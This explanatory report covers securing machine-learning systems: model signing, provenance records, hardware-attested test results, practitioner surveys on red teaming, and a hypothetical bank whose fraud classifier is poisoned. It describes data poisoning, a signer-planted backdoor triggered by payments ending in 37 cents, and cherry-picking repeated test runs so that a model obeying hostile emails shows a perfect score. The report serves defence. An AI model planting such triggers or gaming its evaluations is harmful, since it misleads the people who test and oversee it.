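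Atlas is designed for companies that rent computers from a provider they don't fully trust. The design also accounts for the possibility that the company itself may lie about what went into its model. But it relies on the hardware working correctly, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from things such as timing. The prototype covers two cases, both of which involve fine-tuning existing language models. The slowdown may be tolerable for larger models too. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a study in which protected hardware slowed the fine-tuning of models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%.

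### Component lists

After the October attack, Neely asked whether companies could list which of their systems used LiteLLM and which keys they would have to change. A company can answer the first part of that question with a software bill of materials, which lists every component of a program, including those that other components bring with them. These indirect components matter because a package like LiteLLM can be installed as part of an agent framework without anyone at the company choosing it.

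The two main formats for these lists are CycloneDX and SPDX, which now cover machine learning as well as ordinary software. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in version 1.5, in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, in 2024. The bank can use either format to record which base model its assistant uses and which data trained its classifier.

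A more lasting objection is that the formats depend on somebody filling in the fields truthfully. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif criticizes both formats for describing a model's history without cryptographic verification. Signing the list would prove who wrote it, but a supplier who wanted to hide a dubious dataset could leave it out and sign the rest.

### Four cases at the bank

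The controls overlap less than suppliers may suggest. The table shows how these controls and the behaviour tests from the bank's release gates apply to four problems the bank could face.

| Control | Model swapped after approval | Malicious file from a hub | Honest training on poisoned data | Backdoor planted by the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Only if the new file contains code it recognises | Catches many, misses some | No | No, if the backdoor is in the weights |
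| Weights-only format | No | Blocks code in the weights file, but not in scripts | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, if the server checks it at loading | Only if the bank expects a particular signer | No | No |
| Provenance record | Yes, if it includes the hash | Reveals a missing or odd history | No, but helps with the clean-up | Only if the record shows the extra step |
| Component list | No | No, but shows where the bank uses the file | No, but shows which models used the data | No |
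| Behaviour tests | Only if repeated after the swap | Too late for code that runs on loading | Sometimes | Rarely, without the trigger |

Signatures work best against a swapped model, but an intruder can still replace the bank's current classifier with last month's without forging anything. The older version also has a valid signature, so a server that checks only the signature will load it, old weaknesses included. The server should therefore also compare the file's hash with that of the version the bank has approved for use.

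When the bank downloads a model file from a hub, it should combine several controls. It can accept only weights-only files from publishers it has chosen, check signatures where they exist, and first open every file on an isolated machine with no passwords on it. The isolated machine is probably the most useful control, because most publishers don't sign their models.

**Poisoned data** gets past every control that checks files, because the gang's payments are genuine and every hash and signature is correct. Once investigators know which weeks of data are bad, provenance records still save work by showing which stored classifiers were trained on that data and so can't be safely restored.

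**The dishonest signer** is the hardest case. Suppose an engineer with authority to release models trains the classifier to pass any payment whose amount ends in 37 cents. If the engineer adds the examples for this in a separate training step, a provenance record that covers every step will show it. If the examples are already in the approved data, the record will look normal. Requiring a second person to approve each release makes this harder, although the attackers in October approved their own packages with stolen tokens.

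In both of these last cases, the signature is valid but the model is harmful. The signing method is still working as intended, since the signing program computes a hash from the file's bytes whether the classifier is good or sabotaged. A customer who checks the signature learns only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

### Attesting the test results

However, a signature can cover a statement about a model's behaviour. Spoczynski and colleagues describe a system called Laminator, which uses protected hardware to produce verifiable statements of a model's properties. A supplier to the bank could run a security test inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware would then sign a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test questions and the scoring program. The supplier couldn't invent a score or test a different model from the one it names.

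This would help a bank that now has to take a supplier's figures on trust. The supplier could keep its weights private, and the bank might be able to submit test emails that the supplier never sees.

But the hardware can confirm only that the test took place as described. If the test uses only old attacks, or misses a backdoor's trigger, the score will be as misleading as it would be without the hardware check.

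The supplier can also choose which results to show. Suppose a model obeys 3% of hostile emails. In a test of 100 emails, it has about a 5% chance of obeying none. If the supplier runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one perfect result is about 62%, and the hardware will sign that result like any other. A public log of every run would make this harder to hide, as would letting the customer decide how often to run the test.

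Finally, the bank needs to know that the model answering its requests is the one that passed. If it runs the model itself, it can compare hashes. If it sends requests to a supplier's servers, it has no file to check, and Sharif notes that no system in production signs each answer to show which model version produced it.

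## The gaps practitioners report

Many real companies are less organised than the imaginary bank, where attackers, defenders and engineers join the same exercise and agree on what to fix. Since 2020, researchers have questioned several hundred people who build, attack or defend machine-learning systems, and a common complaint is that nobody is specifically responsible for protecting the model.

### Who took part in the studies

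The first of these studies was *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020). They interviewed the developer and the security specialist responsible at each of 28 organisations. At some small firms, one person held both roles.

Two questionnaires followed, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). The next two studies used long interviews. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) interviewed data scientists and data engineers, and *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) interviewed mostly red teamers. Most recently, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed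 professionals and students.

| Study | Method and sample | Limits of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Interviews at 28 organisations | 22 in security-sensitive fields; no start-ups |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Online questionnaire, July to October 2020; 83 practitioners | Mostly in Europe; 59% early in their careers |
| Grosse and colleagues | Anonymous questionnaire; 139 practitioners | 69% of organisations in the US or Europe |
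| Mink and colleagues | 21 interviews, averaging 80 minutes | Nearly all recruited on a freelancing website |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 interviews in China | More than half had under a year's experience |
| Kakkad and colleagues | Online survey; 12 professionals, plus students | Recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and among one university's alumni |

Later papers disagree about the size of Boenisch and colleagues' sample. Kakkad and colleagues describe it as 72 interviews, but the original paper reports a questionnaire that 94 people completed. The researchers excluded 11 students, which left 83 people. Kakkad and colleagues recruited their participants at a 2023 conference, so their results are older than the paper's date suggests.

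None of these samples is large or random enough to show how common a problem is across the industry, though the interviews are better evidence of how a problem arises.

The biggest recent survey is by SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training and so has an interest in the answers. It questioned 536 practitioners and 57 senior security leaders. The survey's 14 sponsors include Google, Microsoft and several security vendors. Most of the questions concern AI that security teams use in their own work, so the survey is less useful for learning how companies protect the models they build.

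### Who owns a model's security

Mink and colleagues asked their participants who was responsible for defending their models, and most named somebody else. One said it was the security programmer's job, another that web developers would handle a bug, and a third that the company's owner would answer for a breach. Only one, a data scientist working on military intelligence, had a dedicated team for attacks on models. A few protected their systems without being asked. One had removed private information from a dataset because it seemed the right thing to do, and another spoke of "a code of honor".

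Boenisch and colleagues got a more reassuring answer. Most of their respondents said that they, a group or a designated expert took care of model security, but some companies of every size had nobody doing so. The two results may be closer than they look, because a questionnaire can show that the IT department is responsible without showing what it does. A banking data scientist told Mink and colleagues that the security team would be the first line of defence against an attack on a model, but had never worked on a project with that team and described the two groups as living in "two different sets of worlds".

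Teams that build different parts of one pipeline can also know little about each other's work. Some data scientists in the interviews did not know how their data had been collected or checked, and one data engineer knew little about what the models would need. A backdoor could go unnoticed as a result, because it enters with the training data and shows its effect only in production, and each team might reasonably assume that another was looking for it.

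Money is part of the explanation. In 2020, only six of the 28 organisations Kumar and colleagues studied were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large companies or government bodies. The military data scientist thought a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year.

Security departments now seem to have more of the responsibility. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), the full report on the SANS survey, reports that 76% of security teams had a role in governing their company's AI, up from 68% a year earlier. But only 36% of practitioners said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 50% of leaders. Bromiley concludes that leaders believe in programmes their staff can't see. That may be true, but the leaders were a separate group and may work for different companies. There were also only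 57 of them, so the margin of error on the 14-point gap is about 14 points.

Teams struggle to take responsibility for systems that nobody has listed. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents could not see where AI was running or what it could reach. Backslash sponsored the survey and sells security software, so it benefits from that finding.

The usual advice is to write down who is responsible for what. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a responsibility assignment matrix, a grid with a row for each person involved and a column for each stage of a system's life. It leaves the cells blank because the right answers differ between systems. Filling them in is useful because an empty column would show the bank that no one is responsible for, say, the training data once it has been collected.

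The Cloud Security Alliance's survey *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), which Google commissioned, calls governance the strongest predictor of a company's readiness for AI. Companies with mature governance programmes were more confident and trained more staff. But well-run companies probably have all of these traits, so the survey can't show that appointing an owner would make a badly run company safer.

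### Two kinds of expert

In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they knew about machine learning, 35% about security and 29% about attacks on machine learning. Only 17% said they knew about all three. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers found many of their contacts in online machine-learning communities, which probably explains the 82% figure.

Boenisch and colleagues found that 24% of their respondents had never heard of any of four common attacks, including poisoning and adversarial examples, yet 65% said securing their models was important or very important. Respondents who considered security important knew no more about it than the rest. Years of experience with machine learning made more difference to what respondents knew, while the researchers detected no difference from formal education.

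Knowing the name of an attack isn't enough to plan for it. Attackers can develop adversarial examples by sending queries to a model, and one of Mink and colleagues' participants worked for a company that let outsiders query its models over the internet. The participant had heard of adversarial examples but believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems.

Security staff trust machine-learning software too much. Many of those Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attacks on models because large companies had released them. Others expected their cloud provider to handle those attacks.

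Kakkad and colleagues report that professionals with a security background were more worried about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. The finding sounds plausible, but it is based on 12 people and six statistical tests. Only one of the six results, which concerns privacy, would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

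The gap persists partly because people learn what their projects require. Mink and colleagues' participants took courses to meet clients' demands, finish a task or earn a degree, and those courses rarely covered attacks on models. One participant's employer ran lunchtime talks on many subjects, but the participant said none had been about security.

In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), 50% of respondents named a lack of expertise as a main barrier to securing AI, which suggests that the shortage continues. Pentera sells security testing, which companies lacking that expertise might buy.

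Mink and colleagues' interviews offer some indirect support for joint exercises. Several participants became interested once the interviewer explained that models could be attacked. Others misunderstood the explanation at first, and their mistakes became clear only in a detailed conversation. A data scientist who reads the red team's report without discussing it could easily make the same mistakes, and nobody would point them out.

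### Late tests and unwelcome results

Ren and colleagues' interviews are the closest look at how AI red teamers work, although most of the interviewees tested for harmful or forbidden content, and several were university researchers. Eleven described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a flaw in the basic design that late is expensive and delays the product.

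One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester worked on a weather-forecasting system, where the red team found a way to pause the sensors that fed the AI. Managers at first thought the fake disaster reports might make good publicity, but then became angry and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said the flaw lay in the system's architecture and the defenders had no way to fix it.

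The red teamers who deliver such news often have little power. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. At one company, managers gradually moved the pornography work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Red teams with high turnover also lose knowledge of which attacks worked.

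In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs. This avoids a handover and may resemble purple teaming on a small scale, but one participant warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to search where the developers have already looked.

It is much less clear how often a finding ends up with no owner, deadline or retest. SCYTHE says this is common but gives no figures, and neither Mink nor Ren and colleagues tracked what happened to individual findings. Findings may go without follow-up partly because companies don't agree on what an exercise should deliver. Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming.

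A retest shows a company whether its engineers have fixed a known weakness, but Ren and colleagues recorded one attitude that would make retests rare. A manager told testers to use their imagination and skip attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those.

### What the defenders can see

None of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants monitored their models for attacks, and only one had tested a model against them before release. Some watched accuracy or waited for clients to complain. One compared the latest data with the previous month's. That comparison might reveal clumsy poisoning, but it would probably miss a single adversarial example or the gang's few hundred payments.

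Three years earlier, Kumar and colleagues had described the problem from the defenders' side, where machine-learning systems gave security analysts almost nothing to read. They recommended that developers carry out the attacks that would hurt them most, check that each one left a trace, and send those traces to the system where analysts already look for alerts. They also wanted analysts to write detection rules in a common format so that companies could share them. Their proposal resembles the bank's exercise, but they didn't test it.

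Monitoring has since attracted more research. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners about faults in running systems and how they respond. It covers monitoring as a whole, of which attacks are a small part, and lists generative AI as an area that needs further study.

Tools have also been a weak point. In 2020, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer said they lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results.) There were programs for attacking a trained model, but few tools that scanned machine-learning code for weaknesses, as ordinary code scanners do. Mink and colleagues' participants hoped the libraries they already used would include defences, but none knew of any.

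Those complaints are partly out of date. Tools such as AI-Infra-Guard now inspect AI servers and agents, and 61% of practitioners in the SANS survey use AI in red-team work, up from 33% a year earlier. Still, eleven of the red teamers in Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for automated testing but avoided the available products, calling them inaccurate or a poor fit for their needs. In Pentera's survey, 75% of security chiefs said they protected AI with controls they already had. Those controls make sense for passwords and servers, but they won't detect a false label in the bank's payment records.

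Documentation could help a defender who has to investigate an unfamiliar model. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviewed the research and found that the common templates for describing models and datasets leave security out. Developers often don't complete the templates either. In one study Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a model card, a standard summary of what a model does and how its developers trained it, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. Appel proposes adding a security section, which would give the bank a place to look for known weaknesses if someone had recorded them.

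### Attacks in papers and attacks at work

Researchers and practitioners also worry about different attacks. When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. Appel finds that most research on attacks concerns adversarial examples, and that researchers usually study a model on its own and during development. But companies run models inside larger systems, and some weaknesses appear only after release.

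Grosse and colleagues tried to find out what had really happened. Of their 139 respondents, 24 said somebody had got around one of their AI systems. The descriptions were less dramatic:

- Five were attacks on machine learning, three with altered inputs and two with poisoned data.
- Six were data breaches.
- Four were ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
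- Nine were too vague to classify.

Even the first group is uncertain. Two of the three cases with altered inputs involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had altered the images on purpose. In one poisoning case, unlike anything in a typical paper, workers deliberately stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them.

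Five in 139 suggests that such attacks were rare, but the number could be too low, since companies that don't look for attacks will find few, or too high, if some of the five were accidents. It also predates the spread of assistants that read email, and the questionnaire did not ask about prompt injection. The SANS survey's much larger figure, that 78% of organisations saw confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks, mostly concerns criminals using AI for things like phishing and deepfakes.

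The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. That may be true for a hospital that uses its own clinical studies. An employee of the bank who gave the same answer would be wrong, because the bank's customers add to its training data every time they make a payment.

### From the exercise to the next retraining

Suppose the bank's teams hold a joint exercise on the fraud classifier. On Thursday, the red team uses a copy of the pipeline to show that a few hundred unreported payments between new accounts teach the classifier to accept the gang's pattern. The finding can get lost at several points before the live pipeline trains its next classifier on Sunday night.

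An analyst writes a ticket saying that the fraud classifier accepts payments between linked accounts. A data scientist tries the pattern on the live classifier, which wasn't trained on the red team's payments and blocks it. The ticket is closed as impossible to reproduce. The weakness is in how the pipeline trains the classifier, so testing the live version alone can't reveal it. The ticket should name the version the red team attacked and the data used to train it, and include the payments the team added.

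If the ticket stays open, three teams have to act on it. Data engineers control the labels, data scientists the training, and the blue team the alerts. Each can finish its own part and assume the others have done theirs. The bank needs one named owner who can call on all three and, if necessary, postpone Sunday's run. If the fix won't be ready by that run, which is a natural deadline, somebody senior should accept the risk in writing.

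The data scientist then adds 500 correctly labelled examples to a personal copy of the data and trains a new classifier on it, which passes the red team's retest on Friday. On Sunday, the pipeline collects its training data from the main store, where nobody has added the new examples. Monday's classifier therefore has the old weakness, even though the ticket is marked as fixed. The owner should close the ticket only after the red team has tested a classifier that the pipeline produced.

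The 40 test variants may still be on the laptop of a red teamer whose contract ends that month. If they were stored in the pipeline as a regression test, they would run on every new classifier. IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) quotes a practitioner who recommends much the same for generative AI, with automated red-team tests run on every deployment and treated like ordinary code tests.

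A failed test achieves little if it only triggers an email. A release gate would block the new classifier, but a manager under pressure may override the gate because the classifier catches more fraud overall. If the bank allows exceptions, each one should have a named owner and an expiry date, or exceptions will become routine.

The blue team writes a detection rule for groups of new accounts that mostly pay one another. Months later, a data engineer renames the field that holds an account's age. The rule no longer matches anything, so analysts see no alerts from it and have no reason to suspect a problem. Replaying the red team's payments through the rule after every pipeline change would expose the fault.

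| What carries the finding | Evidence that companies lack it or need it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket tied to model and data versions | Indirect: interviews describe teams that don't talk to each other | None; a precaution that follows from how retraining works |
| Named owner | Interviews by Mink and colleagues; questionnaire by Boenisch and colleagues | Only recommended |
| Retest after the fix | Mostly assertion | One experiment, by Huang and colleagues, with software agents |
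| Regression test | No direct figures | Only recommended |
| Release gate | Indirect: Ren and colleagues describe pressure to release | Only recommended |
| Detection rule | Mink and colleagues found nobody monitoring for attacks | Only recommended for attacks on models |

The bank can collect some evidence of its own with little effort. It could pick ten findings it closed in the past year, repeat each attack on this week's classifier, and count how many work again. For each attack that does work, the ticket history should show which of these steps failed.

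### Ordinary neglect or a new problem

Many of these gaps also appear in ordinary software development. Boenisch and colleagues cite an earlier study that found many software projects had nobody explicitly responsible for security. Mink and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of app developers had access to a security expert. Appel describes software teams that leave security until development is over and skip documentation for lack of time.

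Practitioners' worries follow the same pattern. When Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges in AI, respondents named ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were still targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

If the problem is ordinary neglect, Microsoft offers a precedent for fixing it. After a computer worm exploited a one-line error in its server software in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to repair known flaws. That work led to a standard process for secure development. Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and that reported vulnerabilities in the company's database software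 fell by 91% between two versions. These are Microsoft's figures about its own products, and much else changed between versions, but they are a hopeful sign for joint work between developers and security teams.

The first argument for treating AI differently from other software is that retraining can undo a fix without any change to the code. Defences also tend to involve bigger trade-offs than a software patch. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study said a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy in its financial models, because mistakes directly cost it money.

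It can also be hard to tell an attack from a fault. A respondent to Grosse and colleagues described a model that got worse after one family of malware flooded its training data. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter. A strange program on a server is usually evidence of an intruder, but models can make wrong predictions without being attacked.

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews, found that practitioners often didn't clearly distinguish attacks on models from ordinary attacks, according to Kakkad and colleagues' summary. This may be a misunderstanding, but a real attacker could well use both, for example by stealing a password to change training labels.

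The gaps in ownership, deadlines and timing look ordinary, and a company can close them with methods it already uses elsewhere. The lack of useful telemetry and the need to retest a fix even when the code hasn't changed are more specific to AI. Companies should probably close the ordinary gaps first, because a test that runs after every retraining is of little use if nobody has the authority to act when it fails.

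### Pressure from customers and governments

Outside demands can change what companies do. One of Mink and colleagues' participants had earned security certificates mainly to reassure big clients. But a demand that doesn't mention models may not affect how companies handle them. Boenisch and colleagues asked 64 practitioners in the EU how its data protection law had affected their machine-learning work. Most reported no change, although many of those did not handle personal data. The others mostly described changes to how they stored and collected data.

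Companies can also aim to do only the minimum. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry but was content to be the second least, since regulators would go after the worst. Some red teams there tested chatbots only against lists of forbidden words, one of which had four or five thousand entries.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply to the bank's classifier. The EU's security-testing rules for major financial firms don't require a repeat of the attack, so a bank could comply with them without checking whether its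 fix still worked after the next retraining.
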